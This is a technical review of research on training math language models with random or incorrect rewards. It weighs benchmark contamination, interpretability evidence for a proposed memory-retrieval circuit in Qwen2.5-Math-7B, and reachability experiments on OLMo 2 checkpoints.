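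*Spurious Rewards Paradox* tested the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards on LiveMathBench. Accuracy improved slightly, and on the same questions whether the training had used correct, incorrect or random rewards. These gains are unlikely to come from memorized answers, because the problems came out after the model did. The paper suggests that training had standardized the way the model set out its solutions or drawn out abilities it already had. So at least a small part of the effect of spurious rewards seems to remain when the test questions haven't leaked.

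The size of that part on easier problems is unknown. LiveMathBench is hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a habit that corrects many MATH-500 answers may correct few when the mathematics is too difficult for the model. A large gain on MATH-500, which is leaked, and a small gain on LiveMathBench, which is clean, could therefore be due to the leak or to the difference in difficulty. Testing on several hundred newly written problems at the level of MATH-500 would separate the two explanations.

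### Responses before and after training

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization in how responses changed during training. They compared responses from before and after training using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
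|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

Responses to MATH-500 questions changed much less than responses to arithmetic problems, and they changed least with the random reward. Wu and colleagues also compared the model's output probabilities using KL divergence and found that these changed less on MATH-500 too. They take this as a sign that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers, while correct rewards lead it to new lines of reasoning.

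The gap between MATH-500 and arithmetic is weak support for this. In a long calculation, one different rounding early on changes nearly every number after it, so two attempts will share little text whether or not the model has memorized anything. The argument also depends on the text for questions that went from wrong to right, but the scores are averages over all questions, including the many that the model got right both before and after training. The gap between random and correct rewards on MATH-500 doesn't have the rounding problem, but it is small, and random updates may simply change the model less because they partly cancel each other out.

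A second comparison has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues recorded the probability of the numbers in the trained model's answers to 100 problems from each set. On MATH-500, these probabilities were high both before and after training with random rewards, while on ten-step arithmetic they were much more scattered. But each probability depends on all the text before the number. Once a solution has reached "2 × 2 × 2 =", any competent model is almost certain to write 8 next, whereas the last digits of a long division stay uncertain for a model without a calculator. High probabilities at the end of a solution are therefore consistent with both recall and sound working.

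Wu and colleagues use these probabilities to connect contamination with the clipping explanation. They argue that clipping favors memorized answers, which already have a high probability, but doesn't consistently favor arithmetic answers with a probability near one half. They add that on MATH-500 only the answer format was unlikely at the start of training, so accuracy jumps once the model learns the format. If they are right, much of the measured gain comes from the format, and training doesn't need to strengthen the model's memory of the answers. Their explanation also depends on clipping, but Chen and colleagues often saw accuracy rise without it.

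### Does recall produce the gains?

The audit establishes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized a large part of MATH-500. It measured the model before any reinforcement learning, however, so it can't show that recall produced the improvement that followed. Without a template, the untrained model already scored slightly higher on whole questions (72.2%) than it did after Shao and colleagues trained it on random rewards. The memorized material was available all along, and the contamination explanation has to say why the model used so little of it under the original test conditions. (Part of the reason may be the chat template, which cut the answer accuracy on 60% fragments from 53.6% to 20.2%.)

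MinervaMath is the test that contamination explains least well. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found that spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy most on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, and treats both as contaminated. But in the audit by Wu and colleagues, the model completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath questions when given the first 60% of the text. Those questions are longer, which makes an exact match harder, but Qwen also scored barely higher than Llama on the looser ROUGE-L measure, at 31.2 to 29.5 out of 100. Qwen may have memorized the answers without the wording of the questions. If it did not, something other than recall produced its large gain on MinervaMath.

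OLMo 2 raises the opposite difficulty, because its training data contain many MATH-500 questions but random rewards did not help OLMo 2 7B in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The data are public, so Anand could search them for a run of 15 words from the middle of each question that was long enough. The run turned up for 183 of 346 questions, typically three times. The partial-question test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found no sign that the 7B model had memorized the test questions. Three copies may be too few for a model of this size to store a question, or the copies may have lacked solutions. Leaked questions are therefore not enough to produce the effect, though they might be if the model can recite them.

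Recall and code reasoning may also be harder to separate than the debate suggests. One AIME 2024 problem asks for the number of triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the text before the equations. It reproduced both, wrote a program to try the possible values, and gave the program's output as 601, which is correct. But nothing ran the program, which would have had to check about 45,000 combinations, and the response contains no algebra that leads to 601. The model most likely recalled the number. A method that counts every answer containing code as code reasoning would still include this one.

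A direct test would divide the MATH-500 questions into the 273 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete from a fragment before training and the 227 that it couldn't. If recall produces the gains, the questions that go from wrong to right under random rewards should come mainly from the first group. If code or tidier answers produce them, both groups should improve, after allowing for differences in difficulty and length. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a similar one, limited to questions that went from wrong to right. It finds that the model completed fragments of these questions better after training, and traces the improvement to particular layers of the network. But some improvement was likely anyway, because the questions were chosen from those the model now answers correctly.

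In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recommend using contaminated test sets to probe memory, not as evidence of reasoning. That seems right for Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, even when the cause of each gain is unknown, because a higher score can't by itself show better reasoning when a model can recite about half the questions.

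### Clean training questions

Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't be the whole explanation, partly because their training questions were clean. The questions came from the DeepScaleR set, which draws on AMC, AIME, Omni-Math and Still. The Qwen team doesn't list any of these four among the sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though it does list MATH, the school-level set GSM8K and NuminaMath.

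The lists don't rule out overlap, because they describe the instruction-tuning data, while the experiments start from a base model whose pretraining corpus has no itemized list. NuminaMath also collects about 860,000 competition problems, so it may well contain AMC and AIME problems that are listed only as NuminaMath.

More importantly, the argument is about the training questions, when it should be about the test questions. Wu and colleagues claim that the model recalls answers to the test, and Chen and colleagues accept that there is evidence of leakage in test sets such as MATH-500. Random rewards contain no answers, so the training questions don't have to match the test. If the updates generally make likely text more likely, training on newly written problems could still make the model more likely to produce a memorized MATH-500 solution. Clean training questions show only that the model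 wasn't recalling memorized answers during training.

Their other argument is that R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved on MATH-500 under random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not. The 1.5B result suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gain. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out recall, because Chen and colleagues themselves report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model that R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from and the DeepSeek model that wrote its training data. Anand's results for the distilled Qwen models also raise the possibility that a distilled model could pass the completion test and still benefit from what its predecessors had memorized. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved on problems written after it and its two predecessors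 were built, the gain would be much harder to attribute to recall.

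## Evidence from inside the network

A model's response can look much the same whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, therefore looks for the difference in the network's internal calculations. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, and concludes that this training activates a shortcut to memorized answers.

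Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. At each position in the text, the network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Many researchers think networks store facts mainly in the MLPs, and most of the team's tests concern the MLPs.

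### The perplexity paradox

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. For an answer of *T* tokens, *y₁* to *y_T*, that follows a question *X*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid X,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}.$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

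*Spurious Rewards Paradox* measured perplexity before training with incorrect rewards and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. The paper calls this divergence the perplexity paradox. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both measures rose. The paper argues that training gave Qwen a direct route from a question to its memorized answer at the expense of some of its general command of language.

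Neither change requires memorization. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the probabilities of tokens in the model's responses, and Shao and colleagues used no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The model's predictions of question text can therefore drift while its answers improve. A model that gives correct answers more often will usually assign them a higher probability. Llama and OLMo didn't become more accurate in this way, so there was little reason to expect their answer perplexity to fall.

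The published perplexity results cover only incorrect rewards, so a version of Qwen trained on ground-truth rewards would be a useful comparison. If its answer perplexity also fell while its full-text perplexity rose, the paradox would be a general effect of this kind of training, not a sign of recall.

### The proposed retrieval circuit

The team used path patching to find where the improvement arises. They copied activations from the trained model into the original one at particular layers and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. MLP activations restored much more accuracy than attention activations did. Recovery stayed high across the middle layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed very little recovery at any layer.

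The team calls layers 18 to 20 the "functional anchor", which triggers retrieval of a memorized answer. Layers from 21 onward are "structural adapters", which convert the activations into a form that suits the retrieved answer. On this account, recovery drops at layer 21 because the original model's remaining layers can't use activations in the new form.

The patching result shows that the trained model's middle layers carry something that helps produce correct answers. This could be a memorized answer or one the model calculated, since activations from either kind of run would carry it. Llama's low recovery is also hard to interpret, because spurious training had given it almost no improvement to transfer. Recovery was already high before layer 18, so the test locates the end of the useful region, at layer 20, more clearly than its beginning.

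The evidence for the adapters comes mainly from a different test. The team replaced the three weight matrices in each MLP one at a time, two with a flat average and the third with random numbers, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For two of the matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22 in Qwen, while in Llama it rose steadily through the network. The team concludes that training changed Qwen most at those layers. But the test, as they describe it, measures how much a model depends on a matrix, and Qwen may have depended on those layers just as much before training. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones would measure the change directly.

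### One question, two answers

The logit lens shows an intermediate layer's provisional prediction by converting its activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The team applied it to a MATH-500 question that asks for *a* + *b*, given that the solution to −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 has the form *a* < *x* < *b*. They sampled two responses from Qwen, one with the correct answer, 4, and the other with 3.

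In the correct response, a first signal appeared at layer 19, weakened at layers 21 and 22, and returned at layer 23, where the MLP strongly promoted the token "4". In the wrong response, the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model produced "3". The team describes the correct response as a successful retrieval and the wrong one as a failed retrieval.

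The responses themselves suggest a more ordinary explanation, an algebra slip. In the correct response, the model divides by 2, adds 1 throughout to get −1 < *x* < 5, and adds −1 and 5. It then writes a short Python program to confirm the sum. In the wrong one, the model writes a program that adds 1 to the lower limit but not to the upper one. The limits become −1 and 4, and the model correctly gives the program's output as 3. The late signal for "4" could also arise without a stored answer, because 4 is the upper limit in the faulty program.

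This result fits the earlier evidence on code reasoning at least as well as it fits retrieval. The model may still have memorized the question, but a logit-lens reading taken after the model has written its working can't show whether it recalled the answer or got it by addition. A reading taken right after the question, before any working, would be more informative.

### Resetting layers and scaling units

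The team also restored the original MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model, then measured accuracy on the questions they had classified as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 leaked questions | MinervaMath leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18 to 20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21 and 22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Accuracy barely changed on "stable" questions, which the model answered correctly both before and after training. The team takes the larger drop from resetting layers 18 to 20 as evidence that the anchor matters more than the adapters.

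But the first reset covers three layers (18 to 20) and the second only two. The drops per layer are nearly the same on MinervaMath, at 5.3 and 5.0 points, and are 4 and 3 points on MATH-500. Resetting three layers elsewhere in the network would show whether layers 18 to 20 matter more than others, but the published comparisons don't include this. The MinervaMath result also fits poorly with the retrieval account, because the drop is larger there than on MATH-500, even though the partial-question audit found that Qwen could complete almost none of MinervaMath's questions.

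In the second intervention, the team scaled individual MLP units while the model wrote its answer. They chose ten units in a layer using the score

$$s_i=|k_i|\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{|\mathrm{Top10}(v_i)\cap\mathrm{Tokens}(y)|}{|\mathrm{Tokens}(y)|}\right).$$

Here *kᵢ* is the unit's activation, Top10(*vᵢ*) is the set of ten tokens the unit promotes most, and *y* is the correct answer. The constant λ sets the weight of a match with the answer. The team then multiplied the chosen units' activations by a factor such as 0.2 to suppress them or 3 to amplify them.

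Suppressing units at layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling units at layer 25 up or down reduced accuracy, and there was no consistent pattern on the clean test. The effect at layer 18 is small compared with the 24.1 points that Qwen gained from incorrect labels. The appendix results for all 28 layers move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would if the test had 40 questions. Amplifying units in layer 12, well outside the proposed circuit, gave 57.5% accuracy, one of the higher results. With so few questions, a change of four points at one layer could easily be chance.

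A more basic problem is that the score uses the correct answer. If the answer is "2", the formula gives higher scores to units that promote the token "2", and amplifying them should make "2" more likely whether or not the model has memorized anything. The lack of a pattern on the clean test is some evidence against this objection, but the team could test it by amplifying units that promote a plausible wrong answer. If this produced the wrong answer equally often, the intervention would be supplying answers rather than retrieving memorized ones.

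In one published example, the problem is to find an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With amplification, the model listed invented partial sums that passed 2 at the sixth term and reached 2.519 at the twentieth, then concluded that they approach 2. The answer clearly didn't come from the working. The model may have recalled it, or the intervention may have introduced it.

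Changing activations can also raise a score without affecting recall or reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with correct rewards. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, to find which features had grown stronger. These were mostly features for arithmetic symbols, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps. When answers had to be in the required wrapper, adding these features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the scoring ignored the wrapper. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect.

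### How the team chose the leaked questions

All the tests that compare leaked with stable questions depend on how the team identified the leaked ones. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That group would include questions whose answers the model recalled, but also questions it got right because it finished its response, boxed the result, switched to code or avoided a small mistake.

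It would also include questions whose results changed by luck. If a model solves a question half the time, it has a one-in-four chance of failing the first test and passing the second, even if training changes nothing. The MinervaMath results suggest that this happened often. The original model scored 50% on the leaked questions when the team retested it, although they had chosen those questions because the model got them wrong. Training therefore raised accuracy on this group by about 38 points, and most of that gain remained after resetting layers 18 to 20, the supposed anchor, which removed 16 points.

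Du and colleagues similarly identified 29 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right after it. When they sampled 64 answers to each question from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5%. This training also used correct rewards, and the original model's successes could reflect either recall or reasoning. But the result shows that a question that goes from wrong to right is often one the model could already solve some of the time.

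The team says that comparing leaked and stable questions cancels out differences in difficulty, subject and length. But the comparison can't fully cancel difficulty, because the original model got one group wrong and the other right. This weakens two further results that seem to support the circuit. A simple classifier separated the two groups best using their activations at layer 20, and a mathematical model of how activations change from layer to layer found that the groups moved apart fastest at layers 18 to 20. Both methods could be detecting which questions are harder.

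The same problem appears on LiveMathBench. The small gains there fell on the same questions whichever reward was used, and the team tentatively attributes them to better formatting and latent ability. If so, training can also correct answers in these ways on MATH-500, where the selection rule would label the questions as leaked. The reset test also gave the opposite pattern on LiveMathBench, with the stable questions more sensitive than the others. The team attributes this to differences between the two groups of questions, which could equally explain the pattern on MATH-500.

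### A control for recall

Researchers could test the circuit by dividing the MATH-500 questions according to whether Qwen could recite them before training. This split would also help show where the accuracy gains come from. They could pair recitable questions with others of similar length and starting success rate, then repeat the resets and scaling on both groups. If layers 18 to 20 retrieve stored answers, resetting them should mainly affect the recitable questions. If the layers help with format or method, resetting them should lower accuracy about equally in both groups.

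A second check would be to change the numbers in each question, so that a memorized answer would be wrong but a better method or a properly boxed result would still help. To remove the part of the improvement due to format, researchers could also rescore the original model's responses, accepting the right answer wherever it appears, and drop the questions whose responses had been marked wrong only because of where the answer appeared.

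*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) labels problems by whether they appear in a model's known training data, so the labels don't depend on whether the model's answers improved. The study took three models whose reinforcement-learning data are public and, for each one, compared 30 problems from that data with 30 from AIME 2026. Blanking out key information in a question shifted the activations more for the problems in the training data, and the difference was sharpest around layers 7 to 9. The two sets of problems come from different sources, which could account for some of the difference. The models were trained on these problems during reinforcement learning and not in pretraining, so the result doesn't contradict a circuit at layers 18 to 20.

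### Qwen3 and OLMo 2

Results from other models give the retrieval account only partial support. Qwen3-8B showed signs of recall in the partial-question test, and the logit lens showed a similar rise, dip and second rise in a correct response. But path patching found no peak in the model's middle layers, and the pattern looked more like those of Llama and OLMo. Replacing MLP matrices had its largest effect at layer 33. The team interprets these mixed results as weaker activation of memory, but also as evidence that the circuit is a general property of Qwen models. The path patching result is hard to reconcile with the second claim.

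Some of the evidence for recall in Qwen3-8B is also weak. The team points out that the model's continuations matched the real text better when the prompt included more of the question, but Anand found the same trend in every model he tested, including ones with little sign of memorization. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of MATH-500 questions with a close match rose from 3.6% to 21.8% as the visible part of each question grew from 40% to 80%. After he excluded questions that models from other families could also complete, the share rose only from 0.8% to 1.6%. These figures are for a smaller, post-trained model, so they don't rule out more recall in Qwen3-8B.

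In September 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly challenged contamination as a general explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. These problems didn't exist when the model was trained, so the result shows that random rewards can produce large gains without memorized answers. The experiment leaves open how Qwen answers the MATH-500 questions it can recite.

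## Which starting models improve under random rewards

The OLMo gains on newly generated problems show that random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family. But the Llama and OLMo models tested in 2025 mostly did not improve, so the effect must depend on the starting model. Chen and colleagues think it depends on how often the model is already right, while Mao and colleagues think it depends on how the model responds to further training, which may not be clear from its current accuracy.

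### Measuring the damage from random rewards

Chen and colleagues, who reject clipping as the cause of the gains, argue that strong models do better because random rewards do them less damage. To define damage, they take a group of *G* rollouts, of which *n* are correct, and add up how far the rewards of the correct ones lie above the group's average:

$$S=\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}(r_i-\bar r).$$

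*S* is the total advantage of the correct rollouts, without the division by the standard deviation. Its ideal value, *n*(1 − *n*/*G*), is the one it takes under ground-truth rewards. Damage is this ideal value minus the value of *S* under random rewards.

If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, ground-truth rewards average 0.75. Each correct rollout's reward is 0.25 above that average, so *S*, the sum of these differences over the correct rollouts, is 3. If coin flips determine the rewards instead, and five correct and three wrong rollouts are rewarded, the average is 0.5. Five correct rollouts are then 0.5 above the average and the other seven are 0.5 below it, so *S* is −1. The damage is the drop in *S* from 3 to −1, which is 4.

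Averaged over all the ways a fair coin could land, the damage *D* has

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Ideal signal | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Expected damage falls as a model gets stronger only once it answers more than half the questions correctly. The expected damage is the same for a model that gets 4 of 16 right as for one that gets 12 right.

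The second and third columns are also identical, because *S* averages zero when coin flips determine the rewards. *S* is also zero when every rollout gets the same reward, which leaves the model unchanged. By this measure, training on coin flips has the same effect on average as not training. The formula describes what a model loses when random rewards replace correct ones, but it doesn't yet explain why accuracy would rise above its starting level.

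Chen and colleagues also show that when most rollouts are correct, more of the damage comes from groups in which unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer of their errors. However, each rewarded error does more damage when most rollouts are correct. With 12 correct rollouts, an unrewarded correct answer adds 0.25 to the damage and a rewarded wrong answer adds 0.75. If a fair coin assigns the rewards, there are on average six unrewarded correct answers and two rewarded wrong ones, so each kind of mistake contributes 1.5. The two contributions are equal at every level of accuracy.

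The variance formula fits the observation that training is smoother for models near 70% accuracy than for models near 50%, but it predicts a standard deviation only about 8% lower at 70%.

### A distilled Llama, QwQ and a small Qwen

The experiments are better evidence than the formula that stronger models improve more. R1-Distill-Llama-8B matched the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Chen and colleagues also trained the distilled Llama and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B on the past AIME questions that had brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B little improvement. Both improved steadily early in training.

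The models in these comparisons differ in more than strength. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B could write up to 8,192 tokens per response, twice the context window of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. QwQ-32B also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the distilled Llama is the only one of the three from outside the Qwen family. The contamination in the distilled Llama's base model and teacher makes its gain on MATH-500 harder to interpret, although Chen and colleagues call Llama a non-contaminated family in an appendix.

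The small Qwen model doesn't fit the damage formula either. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it started at 36.2% on MATH-500, and the 7-billion-parameter version started at 49.4%. If accuracy on the training questions was similar, expected damage was about 3.7 for the small model and 4.0 for the larger one. The formula would therefore predict slightly less damage for the small model, yet that was the one that failed to improve. Shao and colleagues did see the small model improve under random rewards, but slowly, so whether it fails may depend on the run.

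### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state, given a fixed training budget and limits on the method and the information supplied. They define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\big],$$

where θ₀ is the starting model, *B* the budget and *J* accuracy on the test. The symbol 𝒜 stands for a permitted training method, and "sup" picks the highest average result that any such method can achieve. Nobody can try every method, but each one sets a minimum. If random-reward training raises accuracy by ten points on average, the reachable gain is at least ten points.

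Random rewards are assigned without using the answer key. Imagine two training runs of the same model with the same questions, coin flips and sampling choices, but different answer keys. Because training never uses the key, both runs produce the same responses and make the same updates. Any gain must then come from the model, the questions and the updates, because the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

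### Three stages in OLMo 2

To see when a model becomes able to improve this way, Mao and colleagues took 37 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its development. Twenty-five came from general pretraining, which ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 came from mid-training, a shorter stage that uses a selected mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

Each checkpoint was trained for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems generated from templates and tested on 200 more. Each step used four responses to one question. Each checkpoint had four runs with ground-truth rewards and eight with random rewards.

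| Checkpoint | Stage | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, ground truth | Mean gain, random | Best random-reward run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 3,896 billion tokens | Receptive | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5% |

Models in the dormant stage improve with neither correct nor random rewards. Models in the receptive stage learn quickly from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. Models in the autodidactic, or self-taught, stage can make large gains from random rewards as well.

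A checkpoint's accuracy before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how much it will improve. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, on either side of the boundary between dormant and receptive, both scored 3.5%. After training with ground-truth rewards, they averaged 5.3% and 31.1%, respectively. Each average covers only four runs, but the later checkpoint scored higher in all four pairs.

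Results in the third stage were unstable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Average accuracy across the 96 mid-training runs rose from 18.5% to 22.2%. Fifteen of these runs ended at 50% or higher, while 27 ended at 5% or lower. None of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints reached 50%. Mid-training therefore made large gains possible, but also large losses.

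Mao and colleagues found a similar order in OLMo 3 7B, which improved under ground-truth rewards at an earlier checkpoint than under random rewards. From the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, ground-truth rewards raised its accuracy from 15.5% to over 90%, but random rewards lowered it on average. From a checkpoint late in mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%, with four of eight runs gaining more than 10 points. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, became receptive by its last tested checkpoint but never improved much under random rewards.

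### Two models, the same rollouts

A later checkpoint normally writes better responses, so it might improve because of the responses it trains on rather than how it learns from them. To separate these explanations, Mao and colleagues saved responses from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same coin-flip rewards. Each combination of checkpoint and response set had 16 runs.

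| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. The damage formula can't explain this, because damage depends only on which responses were correct and which ones were randomly rewarded, and both were the same for the two learners. This experiment also used no clipping, so the 80.0% run is further evidence that large gains don't require clipping.

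On the pretraining rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint had a higher mean because of three large gains. It did better than its partner in six of 16 pairs and worse in nine. After correction for multiple tests, the only clear difference between the two checkpoints was in the size of the changes on those rollouts, whether up or down. These changes averaged 13.6 points for the mid-training checkpoint and 1.8 for the other.

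The scoring rule also affects which model looks stronger at the start. Both checkpoints sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the answer extractor could take its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the pretraining checkpoint began at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. Training then lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score to 21–29% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38–39%. The mid-training checkpoint still benefited more, but under this rule it started as the weaker model. They had not validated the rule, so the reversal is only a reason not to treat the original starting scores as measures of mathematical strength.

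The mathematics of random updates suggests how two models could respond differently to coin flips. The average update is zero without clipping, but individual updates are not. For rollouts that the model itself samples, Mao and colleagues show that the covariance of the update *g*, which describes how far and in which directions it varies, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x).$$

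Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's response probabilities depend on each weight. It varies with the model θ and the prompt *x*, so both influence the directions in which the random updates move the weights most. These updates can raise or lower accuracy, and the formula doesn't predict which.

The formula also implies that smaller groups produce noisier updates. In a small study, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight. In an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs, success rates were nearly the same, at 11.4% and 10.9%, so group size alone probably doesn't determine whether a model improves.

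### Training on questions made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues then varied the training prompts. They started from the checkpoint at the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and gave random rewards for its responses to five kinds of text. Four of the five kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The test always used real word problems with that instruction.

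| Training text | Runs | Best final accuracy | Mean final accuracy | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

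Training on real problems raised accuracy no more than training on random tokens, as long as the instruction was included. Without the instruction, accuracy barely changed in any run, although training still altered the weights.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction elicits useful behavior, which random updates then sometimes strengthen. A simpler explanation may be that training and testing used the same instruction, so updates to responses that follow it should affect test answers more than updates to continuations of meaningless text. Training with a differently worded mathematics instruction, then testing with the original, would help separate these explanations. The two random-token conditions also used different tokens, since only the version without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve".

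The experiment gives strong evidence that the instruction makes the model change more, but only weak evidence that it improves the model. In half the runs with random tokens and the instruction, the score rose or fell by more than 10 points, and their mean fell below the starting score. The difference between four large gains and none could be due to chance.

General-purpose Qwen and Llama base models also changed more with the instruction. Four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than 10 points, the best reached 91.5%, and the average gain was 6.6 points. One Llama 3.1 8B run rose from 25.5% to 64.0%, but three collapsed and the average fell by 8.9 points. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains in all three families, though they did so most often in Qwen.

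The subject of the training prompts may also affect whether Qwen2.5-Math improves. According to Mao and colleagues, Clay and others found that random rewards improved the model when the prompts were mathematical. When the prompts came from chatbot conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.

### The best run and the average run

Many of the striking OLMo numbers are the best result among several runs. If a researcher trains 32 copies of a model with coin-flip rewards and keeps the one with the most correct test answers, that selection uses information about correctness, even though the training did not.

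The best result also tends to rise with the number of attempts. In the first eight runs from the final mid-training checkpoint on real word problems, the best score was 23.5%. Another 24 runs raised the best score to 78.0%, while the mean stayed near 14%.

To address this, Mao and colleagues define reachability by the average over runs and report every run's final score. They note that the maximum over runs doesn't estimate typical performance or a ceiling on ability. They also prove that choosing one of *N* trained models conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about the answer key, which is three bits for eight runs and five for 32. They point out that this bound doesn't limit the effect on the score, since one bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a useless one.

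The paper's plots of development mostly show the best run, and the stages look less consistent without it. In another of its tasks, the model uses facts given in the prompt to say where invented people live. Across the four mid-training checkpoints tested, the best random-reward runs reached between 35% and 81%, which looks like the pattern for arithmetic, but the average fell from 54% to 29%.

Taking the maximum also favors random rewards in the arithmetic comparison, because they had eight attempts and ground-truth rewards had four. The learning rate came from the earlier sweep, which measured accuracy against the answer key, so the setup for the main runs already used some information about correctness.

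The gains in the successful runs are real, even though those runs were selected. A model with a true accuracy of 20% has essentially no chance of scoring 78% on 200 questions by luck. Training must have changed the weights in a way that produces many more accepted answers, even though it didn't reward correctness. The best run can show that such a gain is possible, while the average across runs shows whether to expect improvement from training on random rewards.

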